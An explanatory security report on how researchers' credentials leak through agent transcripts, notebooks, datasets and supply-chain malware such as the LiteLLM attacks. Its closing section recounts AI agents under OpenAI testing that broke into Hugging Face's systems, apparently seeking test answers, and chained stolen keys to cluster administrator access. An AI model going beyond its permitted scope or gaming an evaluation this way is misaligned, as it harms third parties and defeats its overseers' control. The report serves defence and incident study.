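Besides the badly protected Figma token, Trail of Bits reported in April 2025 that Claude Desktop's configuration file had mode 644 on a Mac, so any user of the machine could read the keys in it. Any user could also read the conversation logs of the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, which could contain keys that some people had typed into the chat for the model to pass to an MCP server. If other users could also write to the file holding the Figma token, an attacker could replace the victim's token with their own, and the victim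 might then save confidential designs in the attacker's account.

Claude Code's file permissions are stricter. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* examined version 2.1.257 on Linux and found that it stored tokens for connected services in the same mode 600 file as the login. Malicious code running as the researcher can take them all from that one file. For Codex, OpenAI's *[MCP] Add the ability to explicitly specify a credentials store* made the keyring the preferred store and kept a file as the alternative. Netwrix still listed Cursor's readable logs as a known issue in May 2026.

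Users also write keys into the configuration themselves. Teams are meant to commit Claude Code's project configuration file to git, and Anthropic tells users to put the name of an environment variable there instead of the secret. Many instructions for MCP servers still involve pasting in the key, and according to Wiz this included the instructions for GitHub's official server.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% of which needed credentials. About 53% relied on static keys, and only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue short-lived tokens. The paper also cites *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by the security firm GitGuardian, which found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid.

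GitGuardian also found that code changes made with Claude Code's help leaked secrets at twice the usual rate. It attributes this to the people using the tool. These users may also be working on newer projects that connect to more AI services, in which case the agent would not be the cause.

### Session logs

Claude Code records each session in a plain text transcript in the home directory. Anthropic warns that anything passing through the agent's tools enters the transcript, including file contents and command output. If a researcher asks why a training job can't log in to Weights & Biases, the agent may open .netrc to check the entry. The transcript then contains the Weights & Biases key and every other login in that file. The agent also sends the file's contents to the company that runs the model, as part of the conversation.

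Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which limits how long any secrets in them are exposed. But people find old sessions useful. Willison (2025), a software developer with 379 MB of transcripts, called the deletion "nasty" and published a setting that delays it for 274 years. Users who copy the setting also keep any secrets stored in their transcripts.

A command that clears one project's data leaves some files behind, including backups and any snapshots the user has made of the program's memory. Anthropic says these snapshots contain the full conversation and any credentials the program had loaded.

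Ordinary secret scanners are poorly suited to these logs. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. It points out that existing detectors look for secrets written into source code, whereas a skill can contain a secret in its instructions or print one into the model's input.

### Truffle Security's scan of public datasets

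When researchers publish a folder, they also publish any secrets left in it. Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog, searched the public datasets on Hugging Face in 2026. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) reports that the search covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets. It was meant to cover every public dataset, but scans of only about 670,000 of the 815,000 repositories finished cleanly.

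TruffleHog looks for text that resembles a known type of credential, then tries it on the service that issued it. Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data*, which describes an earlier scan of web pages, defines a live secret as one that authenticates successfully. This check excludes dummy and revoked keys, but it can miss working ones, since Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* notes that a network error can make it fail. The total is therefore more likely too low than too high.

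For some keys the company also checked permissions and the amount of data they opened, without reading the data. The main kinds it described were:

| Credential | Live | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Database logins | 8,594 | 3.5 TB of data |
| Google Cloud service-account keys | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects |
| Mailgun keys and Slack tokens | 5,885 | Email sending and workplace chat |
| Amazon cloud keys | 3,343 | Cloud accounts; 907 keys could list storage |
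| GitHub personal access tokens | 349 | Code repositories; 223 tokens had full write access |
| Docker Hub tokens that can publish | 318 | Software images that other people install |
| Hugging Face tokens that can write | 237 | Models and datasets |

Many of these were of little use to a thief. The median MongoDB database held 2.8 MB, and names such as "test" suggest that many came from tutorials. But one credential gave access to 393 GB of personal data about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population.

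Most of the secrets had already leaked elsewhere before dataset builders collected them along with public code, web pages and chat logs. Other people then reused those collections. One key for Infura, a blockchain service, came from a single ChatGPT conversation and ended up in 1,131 datasets. Revoking it would disable every copy, while deleting it from one dataset would leave the rest usable.

The scan can't show how many keys are in home directories, because it covered only files that people had published. Home directories may well contain more, since they hold files that nobody has reviewed for publication. The mix of keys would also be different, because much of the public code in these datasets came from people who have never used a cluster.

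Of the Hugging Face tokens that Truffle Security could trace, about 700 had come from somebody else's data. Owners had published another 63 themselves, usually in a notebook, a cache file or a backup, which are the kinds of file that accumulate around a research project. The 63 include only tokens that still worked at the time of the scan. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the site runs TruffleHog on every upload and emails the user when it finds a secret, so other owners may have revoked theirs after a warning.

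*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found 357 different tokens in the container images of applications uploaded to Hugging Face, despite the site's scanning. A container image packages a program with the files it needs, and developers often build one image on top of another. On Replicate, another hosting platform, an official application included the company's own Hugging Face token, which also appeared in 76 other applications.

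### Studies of secrets in notebooks

Peer-reviewed research offers little help in estimating how many notebooks contain a working secret. *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (2023) ran Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for common security mistakes, on code snippets from Jupyter notebooks. Bandit produced 7,039 warnings, a rate of 0.46%, and possible hard-coded passwords were among the ten most common types. It detects passwords mainly by variable name, doesn't test whether they work and doesn't scan notebook output, so the rate for real secrets could be higher or lower.

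The security section of *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) covers flaws in Jupyter's own software and gives no figure for how often notebooks contain secrets.

Research on software in general shows that leaks are common. Meli (2019) found large numbers of secrets in public GitHub repositories. *Pushed by Accident* (2022) surveyed 109 developers (50 freelancers and 59 recruited from GitHub), and 30.3% had experienced a leak in one of their projects. Neither result applies directly to researchers' notebooks.

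Wiz's evidence is the most relevant but less rigorous. Wiz searched thousands of public repositories over a month and found hundreds of working secrets, more of them in notebooks than in any other type of file. The most common in notebooks were keys for Hugging Face, Azure OpenAI and Weights & Biases, which a researcher might well have on a cluster. Wiz sells a secret scanner, did not fully explain how it chose the repositories, and said the study was not systematic. Its ranking is plausible, but it doesn't show what share of notebooks contain a secret.

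AI companies also leave secrets in notebooks and other files. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes keys found in such files that belonged to LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications. Some of the keys gave permission to manage the company's organisation account.

### Preventing the extra copies

The best way to prevent copies of a secret is to keep it out of cells and commands. Python's getpass function prompts the user for a secret without displaying it, so the notebook and IPython's history record the function call but not the secret. GitGuardian's *How to handle secrets in Jupyter notebooks* recommends either getpass or a secret manager, which stores keys and supplies them to authorised programs.

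| Habit | What it keeps clean | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted input | Code cells and command histories | Nobody is there to answer in a batch job, and a later cell can print the secret |
| Secret manager | Code cells and configuration files | The program needs a credential to open the manager, and it can still print what it receives |
| Stripping output before sharing | Results in the shared notebook | Secrets in the code remain, as do old commits and the IPython history |
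| Scanning before each commit | New commits | The scanner may not recognise the key |
| Turning off history or transcripts | Future records | Existing files remain, and the researcher loses a useful record |
| Blocking an agent from credential files | Session logs | A command that the agent runs may still print the secret |

People often store keys in a file named .env. This is better than leaving them in the notebook, but .env is also a plain text file in the project folder, and a coding agent may read it while looking for a bug.

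Stripping output works best as an automatic step in git, because people forget to do it by hand. But colleagues then can't see the charts and results, which are often the reason for sharing a notebook. Scanners are also slow to add support for new services. Wiz found that one or more popular scanners missed keys for Weights & Biases, one of the three most common kinds of key in the notebooks it examined.

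A researcher who finds a token in any of these places should revoke it before looking for other copies. Cleaning up first leaves the token working for longer, and the search may miss some copies.

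## Packages and models that steal keys: torchtriton, LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning

File permissions do not protect a researcher's keys from software that the researcher runs. A Python package runs under the account of whoever uses it, so malicious code inside the package can read even a private key with mode 600. The package usually still works normally while it copies the keys.

Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. Malware there is usually a new package, often with a name similar to that of a popular one, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Checking the spelling helps people avoid these lookalikes, but it did not help in the cases below, where people asked for the right package and got the attackers' code.

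### torchtriton in December 2022

PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, publishes a "nightly" build with the latest changes. In December 2022, the Linux version of this build depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own index. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. The standard installer, pip, downloaded the malicious package because it gave PyPI precedence.

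PyTorch (2022) warned everyone who had installed the nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December. The malware ran only when a program imported torchtriton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some of those people probably never ran it. When it ran, it collected the environment variables, the git settings file, everything in the .ssh folder and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It skipped files of about 100 KB or more, but keys and tokens are far smaller. It sent the data out in DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up the network address for a name.

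PyTorch did not publish the number of victims. It replaced the dependency with one called pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder package under that name on PyPI, so that nobody could repeat the attack with the new name. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the torchtriton name.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs one interface to more than 100 providers of language models. Attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on 24 March 2026. They had started five days earlier with a different project, and Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces how they moved from one to the next:

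| Date, March 2026 | Target | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Trivy, a security scanner | Published a malicious version and redirected the version labels that other projects' build systems follow |
| 20 | npm, the main index of JavaScript packages | Used stolen publishing tokens to put malware in dozens of packages |
| 23 | Checkmarx, a security company | Added a credential stealer to its scanning tools |
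| 24 | LiteLLM | Published the two malicious versions |
| 27 | Telnyx, a library for telephone services | Published two malicious versions |

LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes new versions automatically, used Trivy to check the code for security problems. Build systems need credentials, and the malicious code in Trivy searched the memory and files of the machines it ran on. According to PyPI, this exposed a token that the attackers then used to publish their own versions of LiteLLM. Trivy may also have been compromised through a leaked token. The security firm CloudSEK reports that Trivy's developers had replaced one without fully revoking the old one.

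CloudSEK writes that LiteLLM's build system produced the malicious versions, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appear to have bypassed that system and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's account is first-hand and fits better with a stolen publishing token.

The two versions contained the same malware but started it differently. In 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, a component that many users of the library never load. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so any Python program in that environment launched the malware, even one that had nothing to do with language models.

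This made even checking for the problem risky. LiteLLM told people to look up their installed version with pip, but pip is a Python program, so on a machine with 1.82.8 the check would have started the malware again.

Many people who had LiteLLM 1.82.8 had not chosen to install it, but got it as a dependency of another package. StepSecurity, a firm that protects build systems, lists Microsoft's GraphRAG and DSPy, a research tool from Stanford, among the projects that depend on it. In *LiteLLM Hack*, Willison (2026) cites an analysis that found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

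### LiteLLM again in October

Another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, appeared on 21 October 2026. GitGuardian (2026) found no evidence linking it to the March attack, but both attacks began with credentials that nobody had revoked.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to a configuration file that somebody at LiteLLM committed to a public repository in May. The file held the master key to an internal service. GitGuardian summarises what followed:

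1. The team noticed the file and deleted it about three hours later, but did not revoke the key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the service and took a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation. The token was not limited to particular repositories.
3. With that token, the attacker stole tokens from two more maintainers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to override the protections on the release process, and another maintainer's token to approve the release.

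LiteLLM had rebuilt its release system after March, and PyPI reports that it had adopted short-lived publishing tokens. Neither measure stopped an attacker who controlled the release system and could supply the second approval. The malicious version was signed and also reached the official container images. Users of those images had been protected in March because the images specified exact dependency versions.

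The October malware also ran every time Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a background program that repeated the theft every hour. A researcher who replaced their keys before removing this program could have had the new ones stolen within the hour. GitGuardian advises against running Python or pip to look for the malware, and recommends revoking keys from a clean machine.

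### PyTorch Lightning in April 2026

On 30 April 2026, between the two LiteLLM attacks, malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning appeared on PyPI, reportedly for 42 minutes. Lightning handles the repetitive parts of a training program, such as feeding data to the model and saving checkpoints. The malicious versions matter for clusters despite the short time they were online, because researchers import Lightning in the training script itself, whereas LiteLLM is mainly useful for building applications on other companies' models. Malicious code in Lightning could therefore run inside a training job, which often has keys for Hugging Face and an experiment tracker.

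Attacks of this kind continued. According to LiteLLM, the security firm Aikido discovered malware on 11 May in more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the Python library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM did not use that library.

The table compares torchtriton with the two LiteLLM attacks:

| | torchtriton | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route in | Same name as a package on another index | Publishing token, probably stolen through Trivy | Unrevoked key, then three GitHub tokens |
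| Trigger | Importing the package | Loading the proxy server (1.82.7) or any Python start (1.82.8) | Any Python start |
| Time available | About five days | 40 minutes or two and a half hours, depending on the source | About two hours |
| Known harm | No published count | Stolen files linked to about 2,500 organisations, pooled with thefts through other tools | Attackers tried stolen Amazon credentials within hours |

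### Which of a researcher's files were on the lists

StepSecurity decoded the March malware and published the fullest list of what it looked for. Many entries match files described earlier, such as the .netrc file where Weights & Biases keeps its key. In the table, "not named" means the published list does not mention the file or folder.

| Location | What a researcher may keep there | torchtriton | LiteLLM, March |
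|---|---|---|---|
| .ssh | Private keys and lists of machines | Whole folder | Keys with standard names, known_hosts and config |
| Environment variables | Any token set for the session | Yes | Yes |
| .aws | Amazon cloud keys | Not named | Yes |
| .netrc | Weights & Biases key and other logins | Not named | Yes |
| .kube | Logins for Kubernetes clusters | Not named | Yes |
| Shell histories | Tokens typed in commands | Not named | Yes |
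| .git-credentials | Git's copy of a Hugging Face or GitHub token | Not named | Yes |
| .env files | Keys for a project | Not named | Yes |
| .cache/huggingface | Hugging Face tokens | Not named | Not named |

It is unclear whether torchtriton took hidden files such as .netrc. PyTorch says the malware took the first 1,000 files in the home directory, but writes that path with an asterisk, which in Unix commands normally leaves out names that begin with a dot. PyTorch also lists .ssh and .gitconfig separately, which suggests that the malware skipped other hidden files. But PyTorch does not say so, and it is safer for anyone affected to assume that those files were taken too.

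Neither list included the Hugging Face cache folder, but that gives its users little protection. The March malware would have taken the same token from the environment variable HF_TOKEN, from git's unencrypted copy or from a .env file. A researcher who followed advice to keep the token out of the cache folder and set it in a startup file would have exposed it, because the startup file made it an environment variable. In October the malware also looked for what Singh calls "AI tool tokens", which could include Hugging Face's.

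The March malware also installed a background program that checked a server about every 50 minutes for something new to run. The attackers could have used it to read files that weren't on the original list, such as the cache folder, IPython's history or a coding agent's transcripts.

Besides copying files, the malware immediately used any Amazon cloud keys it found to fetch secrets the owner kept in Amazon's secret-storage services. A secret manager therefore doesn't protect secrets from someone who has stolen the key to it. Private SSH keys with strong passphrases were the best protected, while attackers could use a tracker key in .netrc as soon as they had it.

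### What a few minutes online can do

LiteLLM says the March versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI, which took them down, says they were up for 2 hours and 32 minutes and that the first report of malware came only after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI should know when it removed them, but the difference remains unexplained. LiteLLM took the safer course of telling people to treat anything installed over a period of more than five hours as possibly affected.

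The download counts differ too. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, while the analysis Willison cites found 46,996 in 46 minutes. Much of the gap probably comes from the different periods they cover. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because one build system may download a package many times a day, and some downloaded copies never run.

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs at the time took whatever version was latest. To avoid this, it recommends lock files and cooldowns. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of every package, so the installer accepts only those files. A cooldown makes the installer ignore anything published recently, for example in the last three days.

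A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and Lightning, which were available for only minutes or hours. It would have worked less well against torchtriton, which was available for about five days. People who install nightly builds also don't want to wait. Cooldowns delay security fixes too, including the one that made Hugging Face's token files private. PyPI suggests combining cooldowns with a tool that lets urgent fixes through.

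### Counting the victims of March

Better evidence of the damage emerged in August 2026, when two security firms obtained data that the attackers had stolen. Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files and traced 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK had reported a day earlier that the campaign potentially exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 automated build pipelines.

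CloudSEK's second figure nearly equals the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive. If both firms had the same data, CloudSEK may have counted every file as a pipeline, and Hudson Rock's count of build-machine records would be the better estimate. TechRadar described all 434,000 pipelines as compromised, although CloudSEK had warned against reading the figure that way.

CloudSEK's data also combine thefts through Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM, so its totals do not measure the damage from LiteLLM alone. Even confidently matching a file to the owner of the systems it came from does not establish that anyone used the stolen credentials (The Hacker News, 2026).

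Some of the stolen keys appear to have stayed usable for months. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of them almost five months after the attack and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. In *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, Hudson Rock connects six later breaches to the campaign, but it reconstructed the attackers' "likely" routes and did not observe them.

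The totals may also be too low. According to GitGuardian, many of the records contain working passwords and keys but no email address, domain or machine name that would identify the owner, so nobody can warn those people. A researcher who ran the March versions may therefore have had keys stolen even if their university doesn't appear on a public list.

The clearest evidence of harm in October concerns cloud accounts. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports the security firm Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could run. Wiz said this fitted a pattern in which criminals use AI services at the account owner's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

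### Models that come with code

A model can also carry code that steals keys. Some models on Hugging Face need Python code that the standard loading library does not include, so their authors publish it with the model. The library runs this code only if the researcher allows remote code, but instructions for legitimate models often include this step. In November 2026, the security firm JFrog reported models on Hugging Face that stole credentials when loaded with this setting on. JFrog found no real victims. The code can access the same files as a malicious package, but people who think of a model as data may be less suspicious of it. A lock file for Python packages does not cover this code. Researchers who need the setting can read the code first and then specify that exact version of the model, so that the author's later changes don't affect them.

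### What this means on a cluster

None of these accounts of torchtriton or LiteLLM describes a theft from a research cluster. The computing centre of METU, a Turkish university, passed LiteLLM's March warning on to its users in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, but the notice does not mention an infection at the university. The risk to clusters is inferred from how the malware worked and how clusters are set up.

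Shared software environments are probably the biggest concern. Many research groups keep one set of Python packages in project storage so that new members don't have to install everything. If one member had upgraded such an environment on 24 March and received LiteLLM 1.82.8, everyone who then started Python from it would have run the malware under their own account, with access to their own keys. In a group of 20, all 20 people could have lost their keys, even though PyPI would have recorded only one download.

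Removing a package from PyPI doesn't affect copies that people have already installed, so the group's environment would have kept launching the malware until somebody rebuilt it. If every member can write to the environment, malware running as any of them could also put its startup file back. It is safer to let one person maintain the environment and give everyone else read-only access.

File modes still help here, because the malware runs as only one researcher at a time. StepSecurity found that the March version searched for .env files throughout /home, where a cluster may keep everyone's home directories. It could have read a colleague's .env file that was open to other users, but not if the colleague's home directory had mode 700. Hudson Rock's data came largely from build machines, where, according to CloudSEK, the malware gained root. On a cluster, it would have needed a separate flaw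 to gain root.

Compute nodes without internet access are a partial defence. On such a node, the March malware could have collected a researcher's keys but not sent them to the attackers' server. Torchtriton also needed to reach an outside server, but malware that sends data as DNS queries might get through if the cluster's name service forwards them.

Login nodes usually have internet access because people need it to install packages. Since the home directory is the same on every machine, malware on a login node finds the same keys as it would on a compute node. A researcher who installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 on a login node and then started Python to test it would have exposed those keys before submitting a job. Blocking internet access from compute nodes helps most if the group also avoids installing untested packages on the login node.

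The shared home directory could also have helped the malware persist. The March version stored its background program there and set it to start automatically, without needing root. On a cluster that lets users run such services, it might have started on any login node the researcher used next, not just the one where they installed the package.

An infection might have been easy to notice on a small machine. The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started and used Python itself, so it kept launching new copies of itself. StepSecurity found that this overloaded small build machines until their jobs timed out. On a busy login node, the slowdown would probably have annoyed other users enough for someone to investigate, but on a large compute node it might have passed for an ordinary heavy job.

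Slow updates may have protected some clusters. Where administrators test the main research packages before installing them centrally, a version that was on PyPI for 40 minutes would probably never have reached users. The same kind of delay left an old version of the Hugging Face library, with its loose token permissions, in a collection shared by European clusters. It also does not protect researchers who install packages in their own folders, as many have to when the central version is too old.

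Running a program in a container, which packages it with its software, doesn't necessarily protect a researcher's keys. Apptainer, a common container program on clusters, normally gives the container access to the user's home directory and environment variables. Unless the researcher turns that access off, a malicious package inside the container can read the same keys as one outside. Containers do make it easier to keep a tested set of software versions.

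## Cloud keys and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The malware that attackers put into LiteLLM in March 2026 searched for Amazon cloud keys and Kubernetes logins as well as researchers' tokens. Depending on its permissions, a stolen cloud key may let a thief read one project's data or take over everything an organisation runs in the cloud. The best documented recent takeover of this kind happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They used one stolen credential to reach the next until they had administrator access to several clusters.

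### Four kinds of infrastructure credential

Researchers use cloud credentials to copy datasets, save checkpoints outside the cluster or rent extra graphics cards. A Kubernetes configuration file lets them run containers on clusters that use Kubernetes instead of Slurm. Many also use rclone, a program for copying files between storage services, which keeps its own logins. The tools normally save all of these in hidden folders in the home directory.

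| Credential | Usual file | Encrypted? | Does it expire? | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | .aws/credentials | No | Only if it is a temporary key | Whatever its owner may use in Amazon's cloud |
| Google application default credentials | application_default_credentials.json, in .config/gcloud | No | Usually not until somebody revokes them | Whatever the user or service account may use in Google's cloud |
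| Kubernetes configuration | .kube/config | No | Depends on the type of login | Every cluster listed in the file |
| rclone settings | .config/rclone/rclone.conf | Only if the user sets a password | Depends on the storage service | Every storage account listed in the file |

An AWS access key consists of an identifier and a secret. Software signs each request with the secret, much as SSH does with a private key, so anyone who copies the file containing the secret can sign requests too. Temporary keys stop working after a set time, at most 36 hours. The identifier begins with AKIA for a long-lived key and ASIA for a temporary one.

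Google's software looks for application default credentials in a file at a standard location. If the researcher has logged in with a personal account, this file contains a refresh token, as a coding agent's login file does. Other researchers download a key for a service account, an identity meant for programs, and set an environment variable to the key file's location. InfoQ's *Eliminating Long-Lived Credentials in GCP with Workload Identity Federation* describes these keys as hard to rotate and easy to leak. An organisation can forbid new keys, but those created before the ban still work, as Stevens (2026) points out in *From a Leaked Pipeline Credential to Bulk Data*, so a ban doesn't disable a key that a former student left on a cluster three years ago.

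A Kubernetes configuration file contains the address of each cluster and a way to log in to it. This can be a bearer token, a certificate with its private key, or an instruction to run another program that fetches a short-lived token. Certificates and keys in the file are encoded as Base64 text, which anyone can decode. Certificates often last a year, and Kubernetes cannot revoke an individual certificate before it expires. Administrators can usually remove the holder's permissions instead, but this does not work for members of the built-in administrators' group, system:masters, because they bypass the permission system.

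The rclone file may be the most valuable of the four to a thief, since one file can hold an Amazon key, a Google Drive token and the password for a university file server. Rclone disguises passwords so that nobody can read them over the user's shoulder, but anyone can reverse this with a key in the program's public source code. Users can encrypt the whole file with their own password, but a batch job then needs that password, so it often ends up in the same home directory.

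### What the key is allowed to do

Suppose a training job saves its checkpoints in a bucket, Amazon's term for a named storage area. The lab could give the job a key that can only read and add files in that bucket, or the researcher could use an administrator's key already on the cluster. The job runs equally well with either key, so the researcher has no reason to notice the difference until somebody steals the key.

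| | Key limited to one bucket | Administrator's key |
|---|---|---|
| Data a thief can read | The files in that bucket | Almost everything in the cloud account |
| Machines they can start | None | As many as the account's limits allow |
| Further keys they can create | None | Keys for existing users and for new ones |
| What deleting the stolen key achieves | The thief loses access | The thief loses that key but keeps any others they created |

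A thief can still do serious harm with the limited key. If the bucket holds an unreleased model, the thief can copy it, and a key that allows adding files often allows overwriting them too. But the lab knows which files to check, and it can end the thief's access by deleting one key. If an administrator's key is stolen, the lab has to search the whole account for users, keys and permissions that the thief may have added.

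Many keys fall between these two, and some allow more than their permissions suggest. A key that cannot create users may still be able to change a program that runs under a more powerful identity. Brucato's *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* describes an attack of this kind that the security firm Sysdig observed in November 2025. The intruders found credentials in public storage buckets, then inserted code into a Lambda function, a small program that Amazon runs on demand. They gained administrator access in under ten minutes, moved through 19 identities in the account and ran AI models at the owner's expense. A lab assessing a key therefore has to consider what the key can modify as well as what it can open directly.

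A key that can read other keys also gives more access than it appears to. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a May 2026 case in a setting closer to a researcher's normal working environment. An attacker broke into a public server running Marimo, a Python notebook program, and found two cloud credentials there. The attacker used them to fetch an SSH private key from Amazon's secret-storage service, and had copied a database within an hour of breaking in.

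### From one program to several clusters

OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model to test their hacking ability. It concluded that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They were active from 9 to 13 July and spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They took about 17,600 actions in all, most of which failed, Fortune (2026) reports.

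On 16 July, Hugging Face acknowledged in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had taken cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters. On 27 July it published a technical reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Delinea, which sells credential management, analyzes the credentials in that reconstruction one by one in *Every credential was a read* (2026).

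The agents got in with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the program that processed it. One flaw revealed the program's environment variables, and the other let the agents run code. The program ran in a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, on a machine in a production cluster.

| Credential | Where the agents got it | What it opened | What could have stopped that step |
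|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | The program's environment variables | An internal database | A short-lived password |
| Kubernetes token | A file that Kubernetes places in each pod by default | The cluster's control interface | Leaving the token out of pods that don't need it |
| The machine's own AWS credentials | The cloud provider's metadata service | The cluster, under the machine's identity | Blocking pods from the metadata service |
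| Tokens for a storage component | The cluster, which issued them on request | Permission to start pods anywhere in the cluster, and so root on the machine | Narrower permissions, and a rule against pods with access to the machine itself |
| Tailscale key | An object holding 136 keys | The company's private network | An identity issued to each job instead of a stored key |
| Connector credential | The same object | Administrator access to most of the clusters that accepted it | A separate, limited credential for each cluster |
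| Signing key for identity tokens | The cluster's stored secrets | New, valid tokens whenever the agents wanted them | Keeping the key in a service that signs only permitted tokens |

The last column describes single steps. An intruder that can keep trying after thousands of failed attempts may find another route, so no one safeguard would necessarily have ended the intrusion. Delinea considers the metadata service the best place to interrupt the attack. Software on a rented machine can ask this service for the machine's temporary credentials, and the agents' pod could reach it too. For about six hours on 11 July, the agents used those credentials from addresses outside Hugging Face. The credentials were short-lived, but nothing restricted their use to the machine they belonged to. Hugging Face has since blocked all pods from the service.

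Delinea says that ten of the twelve steps were simply "reads" of credentials. This is an exaggeration, because its own list includes running code and logging in to systems. GitGuardian also notes that, according to OpenAI, the agents at one point combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws. Still, Delinea is right that after the first break-in the agents mostly used logins that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept.

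### One object with 136 keys

Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in records called secret objects. Between 20:23 and 21:32 UTC on 11 July, the agents read the cluster's secret objects, including the one with 136 keys. Anyone with permission to read a secret object can read everything in it. *136 keys in one object*, by Everywan, an IT provider that sells related services, suggests that objects like this grow because adding a key is convenient and nobody is responsible for splitting them up. A researcher's home directory has the same weakness.

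Encrypting the Kubernetes secret on disk would not have helped. Kubernetes decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains, and the agents had obtained that permission.

Tailscale (2026), whose software connects a company's machines in a private network, proposes two ways to avoid storing keys where programs can read them. A vault can keep the long-lived keys and issue short-lived ones, though Tailscale admits this takes a lot of work to set up. Alternatively, a program can send its requests through a proxy that adds the credential, so the program never has it. Tailscale recently bought a company that makes such a proxy, and claims the proxy would have prevented the agents from reading the 136 keys.

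That claim is plausible, but a proxy does not remove the risk. An intruder who controls a program can still send requests through the proxy with that program's permissions. The proxy also becomes a valuable target. Hugging Face's internal connector was a similar intermediary that gave access to many clusters, and the agents got furthest by impersonating it.

### Three keys that opened the rest

The Tailscale key was meant for machines that test software automatically. It was reusable, so the agents could copy it to outside machines and enrol them in Hugging Face's private network, which they did 181 times. Each enrolled machine received the same access as a genuine testing machine.

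Tailscale found no flaw in its software but wrote that it should have been able to prevent this anyway. It recommends that each testing job prove its identity through the cloud provider, which leaves no enrolment key to steal. If a company still needs a key, Tailscale advises making it single-use. A thief who copied such a key could have enrolled one machine at most, and none if the rightful machine had already used it. Tailscale also offers a setting that requires approval for each new machine, which might have stopped the enrolments even with the reusable key.

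Hugging Face had used the same credential for every cluster behind the connector and had put it in the system:masters group, and both decisions increased the damage. With this credential, the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. A person with the same credential could have done this in an afternoon, so the agents' speed was less important than it sounds. Hugging Face has since given the connector a separate credential for each cluster. Limiting each credential's permissions is just as important, because an intruder who stole one with administrator rights would still control that cluster.

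The signing key was the most powerful kind of credential the agents took. Hugging Face's services accept identity tokens signed with this key. A stolen token expires, but the key let the agents create new tokens and choose the claims in each one. They seem to have made little use of it, and investigators saw them use the forged tokens only to read their own private datasets.

Moving a signing key into protected hardware prevents theft but not misuse. If an intruder takes over a program that can request any signature, they can get forged tokens signed without seeing the key, so the signing service also needs to check each token's claims before signing it.

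### Permissions that limited the damage

Some of the stolen credentials gave the agents little access because they had been restricted beforehand. The machine's AWS credentials let the agents into the cluster, but AWS refused every request to change anything in the cloud account. The agents had sent the destructive requests as dry runs, which test whether an action is allowed without carrying it out. Separate restrictions blocked 84 attempts to use the company's credential store and cluster keys.

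The agents also obtained a GitHub credential that could change code in a few internal repositories. They used it to propose a change aimed at the company's build system, but separate rules on what the build system may run kept the change from taking effect. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released. The agents could not connect to the company's main database from the clusters they controlled, so they never reached the point of needing a password.

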